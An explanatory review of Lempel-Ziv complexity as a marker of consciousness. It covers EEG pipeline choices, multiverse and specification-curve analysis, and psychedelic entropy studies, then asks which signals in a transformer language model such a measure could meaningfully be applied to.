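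An AUC of 0.78 also means that the classifier ranks the unresponsive patient above the minimally conscious one in 22% of pairs. Engemann and colleagues applied it to 66 healthy, conscious people to see how its decisions extended beyond patients. It classified 62 as minimally conscious, the more conscious of its two categories, and four as unresponsive.

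## Multiverse and specification-curve analysis

Most of the robustness checks described so far changed one choice at a time. Two methods from psychology test combinations of choices. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the reasonable options at each step between raw data and result, run every combination and report all the results. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed a closely related method that plots the sorted results in one graph and tests them jointly.

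"Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis" (2016) introduced the method and applied it to two published studies of fertility and religious belief. The first study had reported that the effect of fertility depended on whether a woman was single (p = 0.012), but only 7 of 120 defensible combinations of analysis choices gave a significant result. In the second study, 88 of 210 did, and significance depended heavily on whether the analyst classified women who were dating as single.

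### Counting the pipelines

Even a short list of choices for LZ produces a large multiverse.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Average of electrodes, linked mastoids | 2 |
| Epoch length | 2, 5 or 10 seconds | 3 |
| Sampling rate | 100, 250 or 500 Hz | 3 |
| Signal to threshold | Voltage, Hilbert amplitude | 2 |
| Threshold | Mean, median | 2 |
| Algorithm | LZ76, LZ78 | 2 |
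| Divisor | N/log₂N, shuffled string, phase-randomised signal | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 432 pipelines. A researcher who starts from one of them and changes a single choice at a time tests only 11 and misses effects that depend on a combination of choices. For example, the choice between mean and median usually matters little for the voltage, but it matters a lot for the Hilbert amplitude when an epoch contains bursts.

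The list leaves out filters, artefact removal and channel selection. The choice of software adds further variation. *Open-source Software and Pipelines for Generalizable and Reproducible EEG Analysis* (2026) notes that packages such as EEGLAB, FieldTrip and MNE-Python often implement the same step differently and have different default settings.

### Reading the curve

A specification curve has two panels. The upper panel shows the estimated effect from each pipeline, sorted from smallest to largest. The lower panel has a row for each option, with dots marking the options used for each estimate. If the dots for one option cluster at one end of the curve, that choice strongly influences the result.

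Raw LZ values are unsuitable for a specification-curve graph because their scale changes with the sampling rate, algorithm and divisor. Researchers could instead plot the average within-person difference between two states, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

Simonsohn and colleagues demonstrated specification-curve analysis on a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified 1,728 reasonable specifications, which differed in the storms included, the measure of femininity, the control variables and the statistical model. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Of these, 1,704 had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant. The lower panel of the curve showed that a negative estimate required an unusual combination of choices, and that changing almost any arbitrary choice in the original analysis made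 its result non-significant.

### Testing all pipelines together

The 1,704 supporting estimates out of 1,728 are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be. All the specifications use the same data, so a chance pattern in the data affects most of them in the same way.

Suppose LZ doesn't differ between two states. If the 432 pipelines were independent, about 22 would reach p < 0.05 by chance in a typical dataset. If they always gave identical results, all 432 would reach it in 5% of datasets and none would in the other 95%. Real pipelines fall between these extremes, so we can't judge the number of significant results without knowing how strongly the pipelines depend on each other.

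To solve this problem, Simonsohn and colleagues randomly reassigned the hurricanes' names, which removes any true link with deaths, and ran all 1,728 specifications again. They repeated this 500 times. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the shuffled datasets, so the 37 in the original data are not evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The specifications' agreement in sign was also consistent with chance (p = 0.156).

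Their second example was a field experiment in which employers received fictitious job applications. Applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer callbacks in all 90 specifications, but the p-value for this unanimity was 0.125. The team counted ties as half, so about a quarter of the shuffled datasets must also have had all 90 estimates on the same side of zero. The stronger evidence was that 85 of the 90 estimates were significant, which almost never happened after shuffling (p < 0.002).

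For LZ, researchers could randomly swap the labels "awake" and "anaesthetised" within each person, using the same swaps in every pipeline to preserve the dependence between pipelines. This requires no new pattern counts, because swapping the labels only reverses the sign of that person's difference. With seven volunteers there are 2⁷ = 128 sets of swaps, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016. With five volunteers it is 0.06, so no result could be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

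A significant joint test doesn't show that the difference comes from the brain, because muscle activity could produce it in many pipelines.

### Which pipelines to include

Multiverse analysis assumes that the included options are about equally good. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that researchers rarely justify this assumption. If an analysis includes five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better for each choice, only one of the 32 combinations (3%) is fully justified. The other 31 can hide a true effect, and the size of the analysis makes the misleading result look authoritative.

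They recommend including alternatives only when there is good reason to consider them equivalent. When one option is better, researchers should use it. When nobody knows whether one is better, they should treat the multiverse analysis as exploratory and not use it to decide whether the effect exists.

For the Hilbert amplitude, the mean and median are nearly equivalent in clean epochs but not in recordings with burst suppression. The choice between voltage and amplitude is uncertain because nobody has established which is more relevant to consciousness.

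Alternatives may also measure different things. Dividing by the value for a phase-randomised signal is meant to measure what LZ adds to the spectrum, but Mediano and colleagues showed that it can fail to do so. Removing this divisor reduces the 432 pipelines to 288. With a median threshold, the two remaining divisors give almost the same standardised difference, so counting each such pair as one pipeline leaves 216.

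Researchers shouldn't choose pipelines by how well they separate two states. According to Hou and colleagues, Del Pup and colleagues trained 4,800 neural networks on six EEG tasks and found that filtering alone often gave better results than more thorough cleaning, possibly because artefacts contained useful information. Likewise, a pipeline that leaves muscle activity in the EEG could separate waking from anaesthesia better than any other pipeline even if it measures brain activity least accurately.

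### A setting that reversed the result

In *On the Operational Utility of Measures of Multichannel EEGs*, Darmon, Watanabe and colleagues (2021) used LZ and three measures of integrated information to compare recordings from healthy people with their eyes open and closed. Measures of integrated information estimate how much more information a whole system carries about its own development than its separate parts do.

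Integrated information and a newer version, integrated synergy, require a model that predicts each sample from earlier ones. The model order is the number of earlier time points it uses. With order 1, both measures were higher with eyes closed than with eyes open. When the order for integrated synergy was instead chosen with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, integrated synergy was higher with eyes open.

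The two settings are probably not equally defensible. A single-channel model of order 1 predicts each sample as a fixed multiple of the previous one, so it can't produce a spectrum with a peak at 10 Hz, which requires at least two earlier samples. A model of several channels can produce some rhythms even at order 1, but order 1 is still risky when the main difference between the conditions is the alpha rhythm.

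The study's preprint, *On the Operational Utility of Measures of EEG Integrated Information* (2021), reports that LZ separated the conditions more clearly than integrated information did. LZ was computed on the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of channels that has the most variance. The preprint advises caution about using integrated information as a measure of consciousness, given its performance on two states that undoubtedly differ.

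A method with fewer assumptions can sometimes settle such a conflict. Trujillo and colleagues had found higher interaction complexity with eyes open, but only after they transformed the EEG data to fit a normal distribution. *K-th Nearest Neighbor (KNN) Entropy Estimates of Complexity and Integration* also found higher complexity with eyes open, using an estimator based on distances between data points that doesn't assume a normal distribution. This supports the result from the transformed data over those of earlier studies that assumed normality without checking it. A multiverse analysis that gave both versions equal weight would have shown only that the direction was uncertain.

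### Agreement among published studies

Supporters of complexity measures can reply that the literature already contains something like a multiverse. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and complexity*, searched one database and found 182 studies, the earliest from 2005. The studies used EEG, MEG, fMRI and magnetic stimulation in sleep, anaesthesia, epilepsy and brain injury. According to the review, every study that compared consciousness with its absence confirmed that the measures were reliable.

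This argument is serious because the studies used different people and equipment as well as different pipelines, whereas a multiverse analysis usually reuses one dataset. A single threshold or filter is very unlikely to have created the drop in complexity during deep anaesthesia in all of the studies.

But the pipelines are not fully independent. Mashour and colleagues, the rat study *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity* and *Sensory modality defines the relation between EEG Lempel–Ziv diversity and meaningfulness* all based their LZ method on the work of Schartner and colleagues, including the use of mean Hilbert amplitude as the threshold. Their agreement therefore provides little information about what other LZ methods would show.

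Different pipelines can also share a confound. Slow waves and muscle activity affect most complexity measures, and both usually change when people lose consciousness. Sarasso and colleagues list exceptions for slow waves, such as people who stay conscious under the drugs atropine or tiagabine despite large delta waves. Measuring LZ complexity in these conditions would be a better test of whether it tracks consciousness than another comparison of waking with deep sleep.

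The review's unanimity is also a problem. If 50 studies each had a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, all 50 would detect it only 8% of the time. If each had a 90% chance, all 50 would detect it only 0.5% of the time. So either nearly every study had an effect large enough to be almost impossible to miss, or some unsuccessful analyses were never published. Very large effects are plausible for deep anaesthesia, but less so for groups of brain-injured patients.

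A researcher can report results selectively without being dishonest. If two groups don't differ and a researcher tries ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference in the expected direction is 22%. The chance would be lower for ten similar pipelines, but readers can't estimate it if the paper describes only the successful one. The review's selection rules also excluded animal studies, so it couldn't include experiments like that of Pal and colleagues, in which LZ rose in rats that showed no sign of waking.

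### Psilocybin and thirteen measures of fMRI entropy

Studies can appear to agree even when no one has replicated their findings, as in research on psychedelics and brain entropy. When a group in Copenhagen reviewed the fMRI evidence, most of the 12 existing studies had reported that entropy increased. The studies used 13 different measures on only four datasets, with 9 to 15 participants each, and nobody had tested any of the measures on new participants.

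The Copenhagen researchers analyzed 121 scans from 28 healthy volunteers, taken before and at several times after a dose of psilocybin. They related each measure to the concentration of the drug's active form in the blood, the estimated share of serotonin 2A receptors it occupied, and the intensity of the experience. They counted an association as significant only if it held for all three.

Three of the 13 measures had a significant association and eight did not. One of the three, sample entropy, rose in 7 of 17 brain networks at a resolution of two seconds but fell in 14 of 17 at ten seconds. Both changes matched an earlier result with LSD. A ten-minute scan leaves only about 60 points at the ten-second resolution, so those values are less precise.

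The other two measures were versions of LZ. One was computed on a sequence of whole-brain states, and the other on the signals of 1,000 regions joined end to end. Both were related to receptor occupancy and intensity but not to the blood concentration. When the team interleaved the regions instead, as in the usual joint LZ, they found no association with any of the three.

Because the rule was strict, the eight negative results don't prove that psilocybin leaves those measures unchanged. Doses and ways of giving the drug also differed from earlier studies, and some of the measures may have been poor. Manoj Doss and Thomas Varley, who had worked on two of the earlier studies, advised the team not to use the measures from those studies because they no longer considered them valid.

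The team then repeated the analysis with a common set of brain regions and six changes to the preprocessing, one at a time.

| Change | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Removing the 0.09 Hz low-pass filter | The association reversed for two of the strongest measures, including sample entropy at two seconds |
| Keeping only 0.03 to 0.07 Hz | No measure of changing activity or changing connectivity was still significant |
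| Not removing scans with head movement | LZ with regions joined end to end became significant |
| Removing such scans more strictly | The same version of LZ became significant |

The other two changes, a correction for the signal shared by the whole brain and a more detailed correction for movement, had narrower effects.

The reversal is the most important of these results, because the other measure that changed direction, the entropy of moment-to-moment correlations between regions, had produced the study's strongest associations, with correlations of up to 0.78. The LZ result is less striking because it became significant with both looser and stricter handling of movement, so it was probably close to the threshold all along.

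The team's options for filtering, movement and the whole-brain signal can be combined into 36 pipelines, of which they tested seven. These tests show that the direction of the effect can depend on a filter, but not how often that would happen across all reasonable combinations.

### Fixing the pipeline in advance

Registered reports also prevent selective reporting, by having reviewers assess the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect data. The reviewers commit to accepting the final paper whatever the result, provided that the researchers follow the plan. Topor (2025), in *Can EEG complexity measures discriminate between visual- and auditory-evoked differences*, recommended such a plan by Ponce de Leon, Backer, Monti and Yoshimi, who want to test whether LZ and PCI can distinguish what people are seeing or hearing.

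The plan received provisional acceptance, subject to ethical approval, before any data existed, which is the scheme's highest level of protection against bias. It listed 17 hypotheses and set a maximum of 51 participants. The review also exposed decisions that a finished paper could easily leave vague. Topor asked how the team would correct the EEG baseline, which software versions they would use, and when they would stop recruiting if the evidence was clear for PCI but not for LZ.

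Committing to a pipeline in advance stops researchers from choosing one because they like its result, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable pipeline would have given a different result. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest combining preregistration with specification-curve analysis by registering the whole curve in advance.

*Human brain changes after first psilocybin use* (Lyons, Spriggs and colleagues, 2026) had no such plan. Its 28 participants took 1 mg of psilocybin and, a month later, 25 mg, their first high dose of any psychedelic. LZ rose one and two hours after the high dose. Higher LZ also predicted greater psychological insight the next day and improved well-being a month later.

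The main text describes the EEG recording and cleaning in detail. The team sampled 21 dry electrodes at 300 Hz, kept frequencies from 1 to 45 Hz, removed eye blinks with ICA, subtracted the average of the electrodes and cut the data into two-second epochs of 600 samples per channel. But the main text doesn't specify which signal the team thresholded, or which threshold, algorithm and divisor they used. Given the options in the table of 432 pipelines, these omissions leave 24 possible ways to calculate LZ.

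Lyons and colleagues did check their choice of electrodes and time points, which they had selected by how strongly LZ correlated with the outcome. Selecting this way can make a relation look stronger than it is. LZ still predicted insight (standardised coefficient 0.55) and well-being (0.54) when they used the average of all electrodes at two hours, so the selection didn't create the relation. A multiverse analysis could test whether the LZ settings matter. They may, because predictions of this kind depend on how people rank relative to one another. The team describes the study as exploratory and did not register its main hypotheses.

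### A multiverse for LZ across conscious states

No full multiverse analysis of LZ across waking, sleep and anaesthesia appears to have been published. The closest work concerns other outcomes, such as *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* (2024), which ran a multiverse of preprocessing choices for classifiers that decode EEG. A useful LZ version could proceed as follows:

1. Collect raw recordings, sampled at 500 Hz or more, from several laboratories. They should cover large contrasts, such as waking and deep sleep, and small ones, such as N2 sleep with and without dreaming.
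2. Start with the 216 pipelines that remain after removing duplicates and the phase-randomised divisor. Adding two low-pass filters and two methods of removing muscle activity gives 864.
3. Register the list and the reasons for each option before calculating LZ.
4. Run every pipeline on every contrast, and plot a separate curve for each contrast.
5. Test each curve by swapping or shuffling the labels of whole people, never of single epochs, because epochs from one person are not independent.
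6. Report the order of states within people, the average difference and the accuracy of a fixed cut-off separately.
7. Set each pipeline's cut-off in some laboratories and test it in the others.

The project should include recordings of awake, paralysed volunteers, like those of Halder and colleagues. Researchers could use them to exclude pipelines that respond strongly to muscle activity, whether or not those pipelines support their hypothesis.

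## What counts as a signal in an artificial network

Software can copy every number in an artificial network exactly, without the noise, muscle artefacts or electrode limitations of EEG. The difficulty is deciding which numbers make up the signal, and LZ complexity depends heavily on that decision.

### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which divide text into tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and a series of layers updates it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by Gurnee and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, explains that the stream encodes little more than the current token at the first layer and gives the prediction of the next token at the last.

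Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The neurons are in this block. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The heads and the block add their outputs to the stream:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the stream after layer l, aₗ is the combined output of the heads, and fₗ is the output of the feed-forward block. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the components communicate only through this stream. To write text, the model turns the final stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

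Even a small transformer has several kinds of unit to measure. The table uses the dimensions of the 12-layer models trained in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026).

| Unit | Number | Value at each token | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate of the residual stream | 768 after each layer | Positive or negative number | Depends on the choice of axes |
| Attention head | 144 | Length of its output vector | Leaves out the direction of the output |
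| Neuron | 36,864 | Output of the nonlinear function | Close to zero for many inputs |
| Vocabulary direction | 50,257 per layer | How far the stream points towards one token | At most 768 are linearly independent |

The last drawback also limits source reconstruction in EEG.

### Time, threshold and length

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) uses attention heads as units in most of its models and records the length of each head's output vector while a model generates 100 tokens. This length measures how strongly a head contributes but not what it contributes, much as the Hilbert amplitude measures the strength of a rhythm but not its sign.

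Their time axis runs over tokens, but it could also run over layers. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, suggest that depth could mimic the brain's dynamics over time. For LZ, this axis has two problems. It gives only 12 symbols per unit in Oskin's models, and neighbouring layers resemble each other by construction because the stream is a running total. Suppose each layer added an independent Gaussian random number to a coordinate of the stream that started at zero. The total would change sign between the eleventh and twelfth layers only 9% of the time, giving a regular string, while the added numbers would change sign half the time, like coin tosses.

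Tokens provide longer strings, but they have no fixed duration. A model that splits words into smaller pieces produces more samples from the same text, as if the sampling rate had been raised. A transformer also processes all of a prompt's tokens in parallel, so only generated tokens follow one another in time. Miyanishi and Mitani (2024), in *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers*, define changes of state through generated tokens because a single pass through the layers has no recurrence, meaning that no output returns to an earlier layer.

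The threshold is harder to choose than in EEG because different units have different distributions. Zero is a reasonable threshold for a coordinate that varies around it, but a vector's length is never negative, so the same threshold would turn almost every sample into a 1. Extreme tokens can distort the mean. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) excluded the first token of each sentence, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because activations there were often orders of magnitude larger. If one token in 100 has a value 1,000 times the usual one, the mean is about 11 times the usual value. Using the mean as the threshold then produces a string with a single 1, whose entropy is at most about 0.08 bits per symbol.

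A single unit recorded over 100 tokens gives a string a fifth as long as a two-second EEG epoch sampled at 250 Hz. Matching a ten-second epoch takes 2,500 tokens, more than the 2,048 that Oskin's models can process at once. Newer models accept far longer texts, but a long text may change topic, which may also change the signal's statistics.

### The same information on different axes

Two signals of four samples each can show a more basic problem with the residual stream. Let x be 1, −1, 1, −1 and y be 2, 2, −2, −2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces x and y with (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2.

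| Sample | x | y | Signs | (x + y)/√2 | (x − y)/√2 | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | + + | 2.1 | −0.7 | + − |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | − + | 0.7 | −2.1 | + − |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | + − | −0.7 | 2.1 | − + |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | − − | −2.1 | 0.7 | − + |

The original signals have four joint states when thresholded at zero, and the rotated ones have two. Because y is larger in magnitude than x, it determines both signs after the rotation, so the string no longer depends on x. Both original signals can still be recovered from the rotated signals before thresholding. Adding the two rotated signals and dividing by √2 gives x, and subtracting them and dividing by √2 gives y.

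If the four pairs occurred equally often in random order, the thresholded signals would have an entropy rate of 2 bits per time point before the rotation and 1 bit after it. For a very long record, normalised joint LZ would fall from 1 to 0.5. The values before the rotation are no more correct than those after it, since an analyst could equally start with the rotated signals and rotate them back.

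Such a rotation doesn't change the function a transformer computes if all the weights are adjusted to match, because the model's components read and write the stream through weighted sums. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a model with 200 million parameters, after simplifying a normalisation step that depended slightly on the axes. Random rotations changed the model's prediction error by far less than training from a different random start would have. Two copies of a network can therefore write the same text but have different LZ complexity.

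Researchers could compute LZ after many random rotations and report the range, as in a multiverse analysis. They could also use a measure that rotation doesn't affect. For example, the joint entropy of Gaussian signals depends on the determinant of their covariance matrix, and rotation doesn't change that determinant.

### Preferred axes in trained networks

The problem would be smaller if training gave the original axes a special role, and some evidence suggests that it does. Elhage and colleagues found extreme values on 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their model. They also found that kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution lies far from its centre, was well above 3 on the original axes. After a random rotation, it was almost exactly 3, the value for a normal distribution.

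These preferred axes seem to be a side effect of training. When Elhage and colleagues built random rotations into a model before training it, the model performed about as well as the original. They suspected the cause was Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the changes to each weight separately. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation, because a small model trained with a simpler algorithm had no preferred axes.

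De Varda and colleagues tested whether different models share their axes. They gave 627 sentences to each model, matched every coordinate in one model to its most similar coordinate in another, and checked the matches on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better than the random rotation in all 12 comparisons, but much worse than the best rotation the team could find. Their advantage over random axes is therefore real but small, and it doesn't make the coordinates natural units for LZ.

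Oskin's results also suggest that the axes are largely arbitrary. Two models that differed only in their random initialization represented the same concepts in directions about 90 degrees apart. A model could also use axes chosen at random before training without performing worse. Unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly always about 90 degrees apart, so these results are compatible with the slight preference that de Varda and colleagues found.

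Neurons are better defined, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Suppose the function replaces negative values with zero, so that (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). Rotating the input by 45 degrees first gives (1.4, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The result depends on the choice of axes, so the neurons' axes aren't interchangeable with others. The order in which an analyst lists the neurons is still arbitrary, though, and it affects joint LZ.

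### Complexity that comes from the text

With fixed weights and exact arithmetic, the tokens so far determine every activation in a transformer, so the activations can't have a higher entropy rate per token than the text. The prediction error of Elhage and colleagues' model puts an upper limit of about 4.4 bits per token on the entropy rate of their test text. Spread over 1,280 coordinates, that is at most about 0.003 bits per symbol.

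Joint LZ can be far higher, because a finite count doesn't capture the rule that connects tokens to activations. For example, an untrained network might only assign each word a random pattern of 768 signs. If a text of 100 words contains 60 different ones, the string consists of 60 random patterns and 40 exact copies. Normalised joint LZ is about 0.6, close to the share of different words. If the text repeats a single word 100 times, normalised joint LZ is about 0.02.

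The network is the same in both cases and understands neither text. A short computer program can also generate the network's random patterns. The string then looks incompressible, like the digits of π, even though a simple deterministic process produced it.

When a model writes its own text, users can make it choose unlikely tokens more often. This makes the text more varied and can raise Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity without any change to the model's weights. Giving the model the same text in both conditions being compared removes this difference.

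### What sleep and anaesthesia provide

EEG analysts can also change the axes of their data, for example with a surface Laplacian or ICA. But they start from voltages that mix sources in a way that depends on anatomy and electrode position, and spatial averaging in the brain has already removed most other signals they could have chosen. Laboratories therefore begin with similar observables, even if they process them differently.

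Sleep and anaesthesia also let researchers check what LZ means, because people stop responding and can often say afterwards whether they experienced anything. This evidence doesn't depend on the EEG. No state of a language model has a comparable link to the loss of consciousness. A transformer computes nothing between prompts, so it has no resting state to record. Dehaene and Naccache point out that transformers lack self-driven activity, so they can't reproduce the resting-state signatures that sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury disrupt.

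Researchers can compare a trained network with an untrained one, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did. This shows what changes with learning, but it can't show whether the change is related to consciousness.

### Units from causal power

Integrated information theory (IIT) offers a principled way to choose the units. Its premises are that every experience has certain properties, such as being unified and definite, and that the physical basis of consciousness must have corresponding properties. According to the theory, a conscious system must affect itself as a whole in a way that its parts can't account for, which is measured by integrated information, φₛ.

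*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) explains how IIT determines a system's units. Researchers would consider every way of combining the system's smallest parts into larger units, every number of time steps over which to define a unit's state, and every rule for assigning that state a 0 or a 1. The correct combination of these choices is the one that gives the system the highest φₛ, provided that the units meet the theory's other conditions. IIT would thus settle the spatial scale, the time step and the binarization rule together, leaving none of them to the analyst. The calculation requires setting the system to each possible state and observing what follows, so a recording alone isn't enough.

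For a computer, these units would be physical parts such as logic gates rather than activations. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, analysed a small system and a computer that simulated it. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the original has four logic gates and forms a single integrated system. The computer has 117 gates and behaves identically, but its φₛ as a whole is zero. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that a physical computer would probably break up into many separate parts whatever software it runs. If IIT is correct, the LZ of a model's activations is therefore not evidence about whether the computer is conscious.

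The most serious objection concerns evidence. Suppose surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with parts controlled by an ordinary computer, and the person's behaviour never changed. The person would go on describing experiences even after IIT implied they had none. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses variations of this thought experiment against IIT's claims about computers. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses the general problem. If changing a mechanism can remove consciousness without affecting any response, that mechanism can't be necessary to explain the data. Supporters of IIT reply that a theory should be judged by how well it explains human consciousness as a whole.

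The calculation is also impractical. A computer with 117 gates has about 10³⁵ possible subsets, even before anyone combines gates into larger units.

### Units from computational role

Computational functionalists hold that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whatever the material. On this view, researchers should measure the parts of a network that play a role described by a theory of consciousness. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) take a similar approach in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, where they assess AI systems against neuroscientific theories.

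Functionalism also rules out some measures. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every component's role unchanged, so on this view it can't affect consciousness. If LZ complexity changes under such a rotation, it isn't measuring something that matters to a functionalist.

Gurnee and colleagues chose a signal by its role. They looked for a counterpart to the global workspace, a theoretical system that makes selected information available throughout the brain. For each token in the vocabulary, they estimated how a small change in the stream would affect the chance of the model producing that token now or later. This gave them a direction for each token. J-space is their name for the activity that a few of these directions can describe. When they suppressed this activity, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on complex reasoning.

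These directions depend on their effect on the output, so they rotate with the stream and avoid the basis problem. According to Dehaene and Naccache, the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. LZ computed on all coordinates could therefore mostly reflect activity outside the J-space, while LZ computed on the J-space alone would measure something quite different.

A computational role may still not identify a single set of units. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) objects that applying theories designed for brains to language models requires contested choices. He cites disputes over whether the workspace findings stretch the theory beyond its definition. The J-space illustrates the problem, because its definition limits how many directions can be active at once, and Gurnee and colleagues describe that limit as somewhat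 arbitrary.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) tries to reduce this freedom by grouping a system's states according to how the system responds to interventions. This could exclude arbitrary descriptions, but the exact version of the method is too demanding for realistic systems.

### No correct unit outside the brain

Alternatively, LZ may have no correct observable in a transformer. Researchers validated LZ by comparing brain states, not by deriving it from a theory of consciousness. On this view, the comparison depends on features of brains that a transformer lacks, such as the periods in deep sleep when neurons fall silent together, so the validation doesn't indicate which of a transformer's numbers to measure or what a high value would mean.

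Biological naturalists, who believe that consciousness requires a living body or brain, have a further reason to accept this conclusion. Seth develops this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. But someone can reject biological naturalism and still doubt that LZ is informative about a transformer.

Critics can object that this standard would also exclude many uses of LZ in living beings. Researchers validated LZ mainly in healthy adults who could report their experiences, yet they apply it to rats and to patients who can't communicate. If some differences from that group are acceptable, excluding artificial networks altogether requires a reason.

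The best reply is that validating LZ in one system supports its use in another less the more the two differ. A rat's cortex has neurons, slow waves and a sleep cycle, yet even there LZ rose in anaesthetised rats that showed no sign of waking. A transformer has none of these, so the evidence from brains gives much less support to any interpretation of its LZ. This reply implies only that LZ can't settle whether transformers are conscious.

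## Complexity measurements made on language models

Nobody appears to have published LZ values for the activations of language models, though researchers have applied several other measures from neuroscience to them. Existing studies apply LZ to what networks produce. *Neural Redshift* (2024) computed it on network outputs and on tokens generated by transformers, and *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) computed it on binary outputs. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) tested how well activations compress, but with a trained compressor instead of a pattern count. The first layer was highly compressible, and compressibility showed no clear trend with depth.

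### Correlation and metastability in GPT-2

The study closest to EEG practice is by Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*. They recorded GPT-2-medium, a model with 24 layers (also called blocks), while it wrote 256 tokens at a time. From each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10 they took 32 of the 1,024 coordinates at random. This gave 128 channels with one sample per token, which they scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They ran 15 trials in each of five conditions:

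- Reasoning: prompts that asked for a proof, a plan or the solution to a puzzle.
- Repetition: prompts that asked for the same word or phrase over and over.
- Noisy sampling: the reasoning prompts, with settings that made the model choose unlikely tokens much more often.
- Pruning: the reasoning prompts, with 12 of the 16 attention heads removed from each of the last four blocks.
- Weight noise: the reasoning prompts, with random numbers added to the weights of the last four blocks.

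Their index combines two quantities. The first is long-range correlation, the tendency of a channel to stay above or below its mean for a long time. They added up each channel's deviations from its mean, cut this running total into windows of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens, subtracted a straight line from each window and measured the remaining fluctuation F(s) for each window length s. The exponent H describes how fast it grows:

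F(s) ∝ s^H

In long records, H is 0.5 for independent samples and higher when deviations persist. With windows this short, independent samples give an H of nearly 0.6. Ugail and Howard scored each trial by how close H came to 0.7, a target they based on waking EEG.

The second quantity is metastability, which is how much the synchrony between channels varies over time. They filtered the channels to rhythms lasting about 7 to 20 tokens and found the phase θ of each channel at each token with the Hilbert transform. Synchrony is then

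R(t) = |average of e^(iθ) over channels|

R(t) is 1 when all channels have the same phase and close to 0 when their phases are evenly spread. Metastability M is the standard deviation of R(t) over the 256 tokens.

The index is the average of the two quantities, each expressed in standard deviations from its mean over all 75 trials. An index of zero is therefore the average across these five conditions, and adding a sixth condition would change every value.

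| Condition | H | M | Index, all four blocks (standard error) | Index, blocks 1 and 4 | Index, blocks 7 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 (0.077) | 0.196 | 0.417 |
| Weight noise | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 (0.078) | 0.194 | 0.219 |
| Pruning | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 (0.088) | 0.444 | 0.115 |
| Noisy sampling | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 (0.063) | −0.048 | −0.247 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 (0.098) | −0.787 | −0.503 |

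Ugail and Howard report that the ordering, with reasoning highest and repetition lowest, stayed the same when they changed the layers and channels. In the early blocks, however, the pruned model scored higher (0.444) than the intact one (0.196), an exception they acknowledge later in the paper. When they repeated the analysis with five random halves of the channels, the intact model's average ranged from 0.196 to 0.405 and the pruned model's from 0.183 to 0.364. Repetition and noisy sampling score low whichever layers are used, but whether the intact model scores higher than the damaged ones depends on the layers.

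The published statistics are also inconsistent. The standard errors in the table imply a t-value of about 7.9 for the comparison of reasoning with repetition, but the text reports 2.48, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For all five conditions together, the table implies F = 22.6, but the text reports 3.75. The published quartiles fit the table, so the error is probably in the reported tests, and the difference may be clearer than the text suggests. However, the 15 trials in each condition used only ten prompts, so they were not fully independent.

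Even a clear difference between conditions would not show that reasoning caused it. The recorded blocks all come before the damaged ones, and within a token, information passes only from earlier blocks to later ones. Damage to the last four blocks could therefore affect the recordings only by changing which tokens the model generated. The sampling settings also affect the recordings only through the text. In all five conditions, the same undamaged blocks were processing different texts. If the intact and pruned models had received identical text, their recorded activations would have been identical.

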